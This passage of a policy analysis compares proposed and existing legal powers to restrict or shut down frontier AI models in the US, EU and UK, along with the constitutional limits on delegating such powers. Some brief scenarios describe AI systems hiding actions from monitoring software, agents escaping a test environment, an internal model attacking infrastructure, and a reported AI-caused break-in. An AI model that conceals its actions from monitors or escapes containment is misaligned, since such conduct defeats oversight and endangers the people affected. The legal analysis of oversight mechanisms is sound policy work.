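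Section 8's language is broad enough to permit a compute limit, although it does not mention computing power. For example, an order could stop a training run at 3 × 10^26 operations, which would restrict part of a model's development. An order could also allow the company to run no more than a thousand copies of a model internally, which would restrict the model's internal use and so limit its inference compute.

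Each order under section 8 must identify the developer and the model or models concerned, and describe the acts or circumstances that create the danger. The Secretary therefore could not limit compute across the whole industry, freeze the construction of data centres, or stop a company from buying chips for unspecified future models. To slow five laboratories at once, the Secretary would need to justify five orders. Section 8 is thus poorly suited to the kind of pacing that Amodei proposed in September, which would apply to all leading developers without waiting for one model to become an imminent threat.

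Once in force, an order is hard to evade. It applies to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones, unless the Secretary provides otherwise. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations, so a company could not release a new model trained to imitate the restricted one. The order also binds affiliates, successor companies, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the developer in the restricted activity. This could include a cloud company that knowingly kept supplying chips for a suspended training run.

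### How long an order lasts

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to respond and correct the problem before the order is issued. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary could act immediately and explain in writing why notice was impossible.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is still in force. The Secretary must first have made the full written finding, and must either have decided the matter after a hearing or have received no request for one in time from the developer. The table shows the timeline for an order when both sides use all the time the FRONTIER Act gives them.

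| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for holding the hearing and deciding, 30 days after the request |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | Final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |
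| About 225 | First renewal ends |
| About 315 | Second renewal ends |
| About 405 | Third renewal ends |

The Secretary can renew a model's 90-day suspension any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the risk persists, the Secretary can make essentially the same finding each time, so there is no maximum total duration.

The developer can bring some of these dates forward. If it requests a hearing on day 1 and the Secretary decides on day 20, the provisional order lapses on day 27, a week after the decision. If it does not request a hearing, the Secretary can issue the final order as soon as the ten days are over.

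The government could lose a restriction by missing a deadline. Without a decision on the hearing, the Secretary could not issue a final order, and the provisional order would still lapse on day 45. The Secretary could not then issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless it rested on materially different facts. The same rule would apply if the Secretary did not renew a final order in time, because any new final order must start from a provisional one. Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, the restriction stays in place if officials do not act.

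The Secretary must rescind an order early, in whole or in part, once the developer meets the order's criteria for rescission or the restricted activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The order must state those criteria and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. A developer may apply for rescission at any time and must receive an answer within 14 days, though the Secretary can summarily reject a repeat application that contains nothing new.

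### Hearing, burden of proof and courts

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information the order relied on and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This standard may be low. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal procurement rules use it for suspending contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is less than the government would need to win an ordinary civil case. A designated officer may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary makes the final decision on the Secretary's own order.

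Courts may not review, suspend or block a provisional order until a final order exists, except to hear a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether a company could use that exception if it accepts the statute as valid but argues that a particular order violates its freedom of speech.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company cannot use the ordinary route to court if the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. An order lasting 18 days, as the June directive against Anthropic did, could begin and end without any judge considering whether the facts supported it. The company would still receive a stated basis for the order, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The public might learn nothing, because the duty to publish covers final orders, renewals and rescissions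 but not provisional orders.

After a final order, the developer may sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can. It may set the order aside only if the order is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", the usual deferential test for agency decisions. The judge asks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, and does not reassess how dangerous the model is.

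The FRONTIER Act makes it unusually hard for a company to get an order paused while its case is pending. In most lawsuits, a judge can pause a government order after finding that the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Under Section 8, the court can stay a final order only if it determines that the order is unlawful. A final order lasts 90 days, so many cases would still be undecided when the Secretary renewed it. The developer may appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the district court's judgment.

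A company that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts separately. The company cannot contest the validity of a final order when the Attorney General sues to enforce it. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. Lieu's bill has no criminal penalty.

### The exclusivity clause

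Section 8 would also take powers away from the executive branch. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8 or another law that expressly referred to it. A developer that faced an unauthorised order could ask the district court to block it.

This clause would settle part of the argument over the Defense Production Act. A president could no longer claim that the act's allocation power allows a cap on a training run on the grounds that the run is dangerous. The government could still place priority orders for chips and allocate computing to a real defence programme, because those actions have a different purpose.

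The clause's weakness is that it depends on the government's reasons for acting. It applies to an action taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in force in June, Commerce could have defended its letter to Anthropic as a measure to keep technology from foreign military users. Anthropic would then have had to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real motive. Courts can examine that question, but companies seldom have the internal government documents they would need to win.

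The clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills as introduced, because Lieu's bill does not refer to section 8. An order that the Secretary of Homeland Security issued after an incident would remain enforceable if it was based only on what had already happened. If the Secretary justified it by a possible future catastrophe, the company could argue that it was unenforceable. Congress would need to add a cross-reference or choose one of the two powers.

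### How the two powers compare

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Size of model | Over $100 million of compute | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | $500 million a year from the system | None |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk exists |
| Training runs | Doubtful | Yes |
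| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| First appeal | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days | Hearing request within 10 days, decision within 30 more |
| First court | D.C. Circuit, petition within 60 days | D.C. district court, after a final order |
| Highest civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation |

The greatest practical difference between the bills is what triggers an official's power to act. Suppose a popular commercial model starts hiding some of its actions from its monitoring software, but nobody has been harmed. Homeland Security could act at once under Lieu's bill because concealment is a covered incident. Commerce would first have to connect the concealment to a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

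Suppose a laboratory is still training a model, and early tests suggest that it could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The FRONTIER Act fits this case well because it covers development and lets the Secretary act on a risk before it causes harm. Lieu's bill gives officials almost no power here because no covered incident has occurred, the model has no customers, and the finding came from a structured test.

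Each bill also lacks a safeguard that the other provides. Lieu's bill would let a company go to an appeals court soon after an order, but the restriction might never end. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would give every order an end date but keep companies out of court for up to 45 days. Six weeks offline could do more damage to a company that sells access to a model than the fine would.

### A ban set by Congress itself

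Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have announced a proposal to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that would greatly exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Congress itself would impose the ban, and officials would enforce it. Under both July bills, by contrast, a company may train any model until a secretary makes a finding against it.

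This approach leaves much less to the judgment of a single official. It also removes the risk that a secretary who favours the industry, or fears losing ground to China, will never use the power. A ban continues until Congress repeals it, unless the law sets an end date.

A direct ban on superintelligence is difficult to define. Officials can count the operations in a training run while it is under way, but they have no comparable measure of superintelligence. A developer could deny that its next model would qualify, and the model would already exist by the time a court had evidence either way. Congress could add a measurable substitute, such as a ceiling on training compute, but this would block some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. It could instead let an agency decide which systems count as superintelligent, but this would bring back much of the official discretion that a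 direct ban is supposed to avoid.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires and must be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and later divided among House committees. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. In mid-September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces could be combined for a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

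The midterm elections on 3 November, in which Democrats won both chambers, changed those plans. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary of the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the main change concerns state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Under the revision, federal law would set a minimum, and state laws that protect the public more strongly would remain in force.

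The July text would bar states from requiring developers to obtain "certification" or "other approval" before training or releasing a model, so it would probably have stopped a state from licensing large training runs. With a federal floor, the state could argue that its licence was simply a stronger protection. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a milder example, a failed Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10^26 threshold. The July text would have barred the core of that bill, while the revised summary would let a similar law stand.

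*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's co-author, Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes and that she might advance the bill without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The emergency power is not among the reported changes, but Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so Section 8 could return in January unchanged or quite different.

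Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that senators negotiating their own bill wanted it to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. The draft would override state AI laws, so it conflicts with Trahan's revision on the issue where she has changed her position most.

The most likely action on compute in this Congress's remaining weeks is a limit on chip exports. Members of both parties want to attach limits on chip sales to the annual defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support the idea. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and would also ban remote access to them. Such a law would reduce the compute available to Chinese developers but would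 not affect American training runs.

The new Congress will be more favourable to a domestic power. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes emerging support in both parties for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members.

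## What powers do the European Union and the United Kingdom have or propose?

European Union law lets officials take a dangerous general-purpose AI model off the market. The United Kingdom has no equivalent, but a cybersecurity bill before its Parliament would let ministers give binding orders to data centres and other essential services. Members of both Houses have tried to add an emergency shutdown power to the bill. None of these measures caps compute, although the EU uses a compute threshold to decide which models need the closest supervision.

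### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models and works through its AI Office.

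The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from very advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Ten thousand leading chips of 2023 could perform that many operations in about twelve days, for roughly $5.6 million at two dollars per chip-hour.

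A company may cross this threshold freely, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of doing so, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

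### From suspicion to restriction

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or meets the conditions for systemic risk but has gone unnoticed. The Commission can also open an investigation without an alert.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents a company must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Office can bring in outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

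Article 93 contains the power to restrict. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a company:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

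Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers copies that customers already have. Although the power is worded as a "request", a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €900 million.

The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission orders a company to reduce a risk, but does not expressly require one before the harsher step of a withdrawal or recall. The only written test for those is that they be "necessary and appropriate", which the Commission could use to act quickly in an emergency. A company would argue that EU law requires every such measure to be proportionate, and that officials would struggle to show this without examining the model.

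The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure, and the Commission can close the case by making the company's promises binding. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

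### Can the Commission stop a training run?

The Commission probably cannot order a company to stop training a model that has not reached the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Commission's power to restrict covers "making available on the market", which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines as supplying a model for distribution or use on the Union market. A Californian laboratory could comply with a withdrawal order by cutting off its European customers, and then continue training the same model at home.

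The Commission's powers can arguably be read more widely. A company must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. The duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. If a company is further training a model that is already on sale, the Commission could try to order a pause as a way of reducing risk.

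This argument is much weaker for a model that a company uses only internally. The Act's preamble indicates that its duties should not apply to a company's own model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. For this reason, the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for July's break-in at Hugging Face might well have fallen outside the Commission's power.

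The Act can still influence training by putting a developer's European revenue at risk. A developer that expects to lose European customers has less reason to pay for a large training run, or more reason to fix the model before the run ends. The size of this effect depends on how much the developer earns in Europe.

### Who can change the threshold

Article 51 lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators, so that the test keeps up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, a binding measure that it adopts under a power in existing legislation, without a new act of the EU's legislature.

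Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states and send the finished act to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Neither institution can amend the act, but either can block it by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

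Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power itself at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. Otherwise the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five, unless one of them opposes renewal at least three months before the first term ends.

These controls apply to a fairly narrow power. The Commission can move the threshold to change which companies have to test and report on their models. It cannot ban training above the threshold, because the EU's treaties allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. Such a ban would need new legislation.

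### EU enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By late November, it did not appear to have announced any fine, or any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model.

The Commission may be willing to act even if it has taken no public action. Officials can request documents and hold a structured dialogue in private, and an investigation that includes a technical evaluation could easily take more than four months. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance. But Article 93 remains untested, and no court has ruled on its scope.

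### The British bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under the country's cybersecurity rules, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the rules would cover a data centre if its computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs it solely for its own needs.

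A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt can power nearly 800 of these chips. Running nonstop at full speed, they would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations. A private 10-megawatt site could do it in about five months. The bill would therefore cover almost any British data centre large enough to train a frontier model, and many unrelated to AI.

The bill would also let ministers give orders for national security. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for the bill in the House of Commons, said in a debate on 16 June that the Secretary of State could direct a regulated organisation to act if a compromise of its network threatened national security (Hansard, 2026). Narayan's example was an order to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

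In September the government proposed to extend these powers to suppliers. Under its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), ministers could order an organisation that provides essential services to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to remove or disable them. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. Ministers could withhold their reasons, and forbid the organisation to reveal that the order exists, if national security required it. They could therefore order a hospital to disconnect an AI model, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

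### The proposal to shut down data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The amendment would let the government make regulations that allow the Secretary of State to shut down data centres, or AI systems that they run, in an "AI security or operational emergency". It had eleven other sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

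The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must have a "reasonable likelihood" of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant loss of national security capability, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. Sobel told the Commons that this matched the high-impact level in the government's national risk register, but his text does not mention the register or give any figures.

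Because the trigger requires a compromised network, a chatbot that helped someone make a dangerous virus would not meet it. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services, so Sobel's text would give the Secretary of State no grounds to act if a laboratory's secret internal model attacked the power grid.

The amendment includes more provisions than the government's own powers for making a shutdown work. Operators of data centres used for AI would have to install the necessary equipment, provide secure communication channels for the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. Sobel expected the cost to be minimal because only a handful of data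 centres would need new equipment, though he gave no estimate.

The Secretary of State would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Sobel's amendment sets no end date for a shutdown. He cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law, as a precedent for intervention on this scale.

Sobel also told the Commons that any operator under a shutdown order could go straight to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the order and award compensation. But his text lets operators do this only to challenge the powers used against those who break the rules on equipment and drills, such as closing their premises. It does not mention the emergency shutdown order. An operator could still seek judicial review of that order, but the court would normally consider only whether the minister acted lawfully, and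 would seldom award compensation.

### What happened to the amendment

Sobel did not ask for a vote. Narayan replied that the bill's existing powers provided a backstop, and agreed to meet him. Opposition amendments that went to a vote that day lost heavily. One that would have created a register of hostile states failed by 151 to 258, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

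Narayan's answer was only partly convincing. A data centre would be a regulated organisation, so a minister could arguably order it to isolate a group of chips after an attack. But Narayan did not point to any duty to install an off switch or practise using it, and that duty was the most practical part of Sobel's proposal.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords in August. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and adds prison terms of up to two years. It also closes the gap for internal models, because an emergency could arise from any AI system "operating from data centres". Ministers could still switch off an individual AI system only if it was widely used, so to stop an internal model they would have to close the data centre running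 it.

The new version also has a drafting error. Clement-Jones added a subsection on penalties but left the later cross-references unchanged. As a result, the duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court refers to the penalties instead of the powers to close premises and turn off systems.

The government opposed this version too, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", Mondaq reports. Its objection blocked the amendment in Grand Committee, where the Lords do not vote and a single objection defeats an amendment. Clement-Jones would have to propose it again at a later stage.

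On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Sobel planned a separate AI Security Bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without government support.

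### Model, market or building

| Power | What it acts on | Could it stop a training run? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A model's place on the EU market | Probably not before release | In force |
| UK national security directions | A regulated organisation's systems | Arguably, in a British data centre | In the bill |
| UK supplier directions | A customer's use of a product | No | Government amendment |
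| Sobel and Clement-Jones proposals | A data centre or a widely used AI system | Yes, by closing the data centre | Government opposed |

Restricting market access works well against a foreign company. If a model runs on servers in Virginia, the Commission can order its owner to stop supplying Europeans and fine the owner for refusing. Closing a data centre in London would not affect that model. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, supports emergency powers but argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that Britain depends too heavily on foreign technology for them to be enough. His company would gain if customers moved to British providers, but he is right that a British minister cannot disconnect a server in the United States.

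Shutting down a data centre is more useful than removing a model from the market when the danger comes from inside the data centre. If agents escape from a test in a British data centre, cutting the power stops them there, whether or not their developer has any customers. Removing the model from the market would leave those agents running. A shutdown would also stop any training run in the same building, and hospitals or banks with systems there would lose service unless they had a backup elsewhere.

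For slowing AI rather than stopping it, the European power is more flexible than the British proposals. The Commission can restrict a model without withdrawing it, for example by limiting who may use it. In both British proposals, the emergency order can only be a "shutdown". Both proposals also allow "any other action necessary to control the risk", but only if the minister reasonably believes that an operator has broken the rules on equipment and drills, or may be about to. Neither power would let a minister make a law-abiding data centre run at half capacity, so that authority would have to come from another part of the bill.

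## How much of this power may Congress hand over?

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The courts have long held that Congress may not pass that power on, but it may leave officials considerable judgement in carrying out a law. The Constitution has no rule like the EU's on the "non-essential" parts of a law.

A company subject to a compute cap could challenge it in two ways. It could argue under the nondelegation doctrine that the statute is invalid because Congress gave the official too much discretion. Or it could accept that the statute is valid but argue under the major questions doctrine that its wording does not authorize a cap.

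### The intelligible principle

The main test for delegation dates from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and let the president raise or lower it by up to half to offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad. An importer objected that only Congress could set a tariff. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

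*Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gives the Supreme Court's fullest recent account of the test. Judges ask whether Congress has made clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. The standards must also be definite enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed them. Congress has to give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one, so a power to slow every frontier laboratory would need substantial guidance.

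Only two delegations have ever failed this test, both in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil pumped in excess of state quotas, without saying when or why he should. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond a wish to revive the economy.

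*Panama Refining* is the closer precedent for compute because it concerned a power to restrict an industry's output. If Congress let the president "prohibit the training of AI models above 10^26 operations" and said nothing more, the law would set a precise threshold but, like the oil law, would give no standard for when the president should use the power.

Congress can avoid that defect without writing much. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court upheld a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Under that law, the agency sets a nationwide numerical limit, much as an agency would in setting a compute ceiling.

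Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives more guidance than that in its definition of a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act is looser because its "loss-of-control scenario" is broad, but it too names the events that trigger the power and requires a proportionate response. Both bills would probably pass the current test.

### The dissent in Gundy

The test could become stricter. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court voted five to three to uphold a law that required sex offenders to register and let the Attorney General decide how far it applied to people convicted before Congress passed it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined in dissent by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that the modern test had drifted far from what the Court meant in 1928.

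In Gorsuch's view, Congress must make the policy decisions that govern private conduct. Officials may fill in details or find the facts that trigger a rule Congress has written. Congress could satisfy this view by banning training runs above 10^27 operations whenever the Secretary of Commerce finds that an uncontrolled model is attacking critical infrastructure, because the Secretary would only be finding a fact. If the Secretary could also choose the ceiling, Gorsuch would probably say that Congress had left the main decision to the Secretary.

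This stricter test has never had a majority. Roberts, who joined the *Gundy* dissent, voted with the majority in *Consumers' Research* six years later. Gorsuch, Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito dissented.

### Does a delegated power need a numerical ceiling?

The challengers in *Consumers' Research* argued that Congress must set a rate or a maximum amount when it lets an agency raise money. The case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much they pay.

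Each quarter, the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue from the services it counts. Every company then pays the resulting percentage of its own revenue. The rate was 25.2 per cent in early 2022, the quarter at issue in the lawsuit, and almost 37 per cent by the spring of 2025. Congress had set no rate or maximum and had told the FCC only to collect what was "sufficient".

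The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, pointed out that the Court had twice refused to make a special rule for taxes, in *Hampton* and again in 1989. Such a rule would also endanger many other laws, including those that let bank regulators charge banks for the cost of supervising them.

Kagan's argument about numerical limits matters most for compute. She imagined a law that let the FCC collect any sum up to $5 trillion. That law would pass the challengers' test because it set a maximum, even though the agency could do almost anything. A law with strict criteria but no figure would fail. She wrote that the word "sufficient" sets both a floor and a ceiling. A friend who is asked to order sufficient food for five people and orders 500 boxes of pizza has not followed instructions.

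The word "sufficient" limited the FCC only because Congress had also defined what the money was for. It had to go to affordable services that were essential to education, health or safety and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers.

A compute statute would need the same two parts. A law that let Commerce cut any company's compute "by up to 99 per cent" would barely limit the Secretary, even though it contained a number. A law that allowed a cut "sufficient to prevent" a particular harm could limit the Secretary tightly without a number, if Congress defined the harm. If the law instead allowed a cut "sufficient to keep AI safe", the Secretary could defend nearly any cut.

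Gorsuch replied that taxing is so great a power that Congress must set the rate or at least cap the total. As far as he could find, the Court had never let an agency tax people at home without a rate from Congress. He also argued that the ceiling in words had not held. The companies' rate had risen from under 4 per cent in 1998, and spending had nearly doubled after inflation. (He conceded that the rate had gone up partly because revenue from phone calls had shrunk.)

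Kagan answered that some of the programmes were only starting in 1998. If the comparison starts in 1999, charges rose from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her choice of year seems fairer, but the dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agency has kept within a limit expressed in words. Inspectors could more easily check a ceiling set in operations or chip-hours, which is a practical reason to include one even though the Constitution does not require it.

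Gorsuch also objected that a phrase can give officials guidance in one field and little in another, an objection that would be stronger for AI than it was for telephones. Judges know what a "just and reasonable" price means for a railway or an electricity company because they have decided such cases for more than a century. They have no comparable experience with a "safe" amount of compute, so Congress would have to define the term more fully.

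The three dissenting justices would expect a tax statute to contain the rate or a limit on the total collected. That rule would not affect an ordinary compute cap, but it would matter if Congress tried to slow training by charging developers for each operation.

### The major questions doctrine

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a plan to move electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Environmental Protection Agency had based the plan on its authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court held that this general phrase did not give the agency power to remake the national electricity supply. An agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show "clear congressional authorization" for it.

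The same reasoning would apply to a law that told an agency to set "appropriate standards for AI safety". The agency could probably use that law to require tests or better security at each laboratory. A court would be much less likely to let the agency decide how much AI training the whole country may do.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. The emergency powers act lets a president "regulate" the importation of foreign property, and Trump had used it to impose tariffs at any rate, on any country, for any length of time. Six justices ruled that "regulate" does not include a power to tax, and the government could not name any statute in which it did.

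This holding would not settle a company's challenge to a compute cap, because a tariff is a tax and a cap is an ordinary form of regulation. The definition of "regulate" that the Court used includes directing something "by rule or restriction". The justices also declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends.

The company would find more help in the part of the opinion that Roberts wrote for himself, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who relied on the major questions doctrine. They noted that no president had used the act to impose tariffs in its half-century, and that the power Trump claimed had no limit on amount or duration. When Congress does delegate power over tariffs, it says so and adds limits. One statute, for example, allows a surcharge of up to 15 per cent for 150 days.

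They also refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, and quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning from the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". A president who interpreted an old emergency law as authorizing an industry-wide compute cap would face all these objections.

The law firm Dorsey calls this part of the opinion non-precedential because only three justices joined it. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Brett Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. Kavanaugh had argued in *Consumers' Research* that the doctrine does not suit national security, where Congress usually intends to give the president discretion. The government would surely describe a compute cap as a national security measure. If all three dissenters accepted that description, the government would still need two more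 votes for a majority.

The outcome would be hard to predict, but Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that an official may limit the computing power used to train AI models. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency this kind of explicit authority in 2020, when it told the agency to phase down certain refrigerant gases through a system of allowances. The Defense Production Act contains no similar provision for AI, and apparently no president has used its allocation power to hold back a technology because it was dangerous.

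### Who may hold the power?

Congress can no longer create a board of experts that has authority to give orders to companies and whose members the president cannot dismiss for political reasons, although some people would rather trust this power to such a board. Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case on which Congress had relied to create many independent agencies.

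The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, remains independent. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* attributes this to the bank's singular role in monetary policy. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts acknowledged that some offices, such as the Federal Reserve and the federal courts, do not carry executive power. A board that ordered laboratories to stop training would be enforcing a law against private companies, which is plainly executive power, so comparing it to the Federal Reserve would probably not protect its independence.

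Congress could still require a board to vote and publish its reasons, as long as the president could dismiss the members. But a president could remove officials for ordering any limit at all, or for refusing to limit a laboratory against which the president held a grudge. Without job security for officials, the statute's criteria and the courts have to protect against both abuses.

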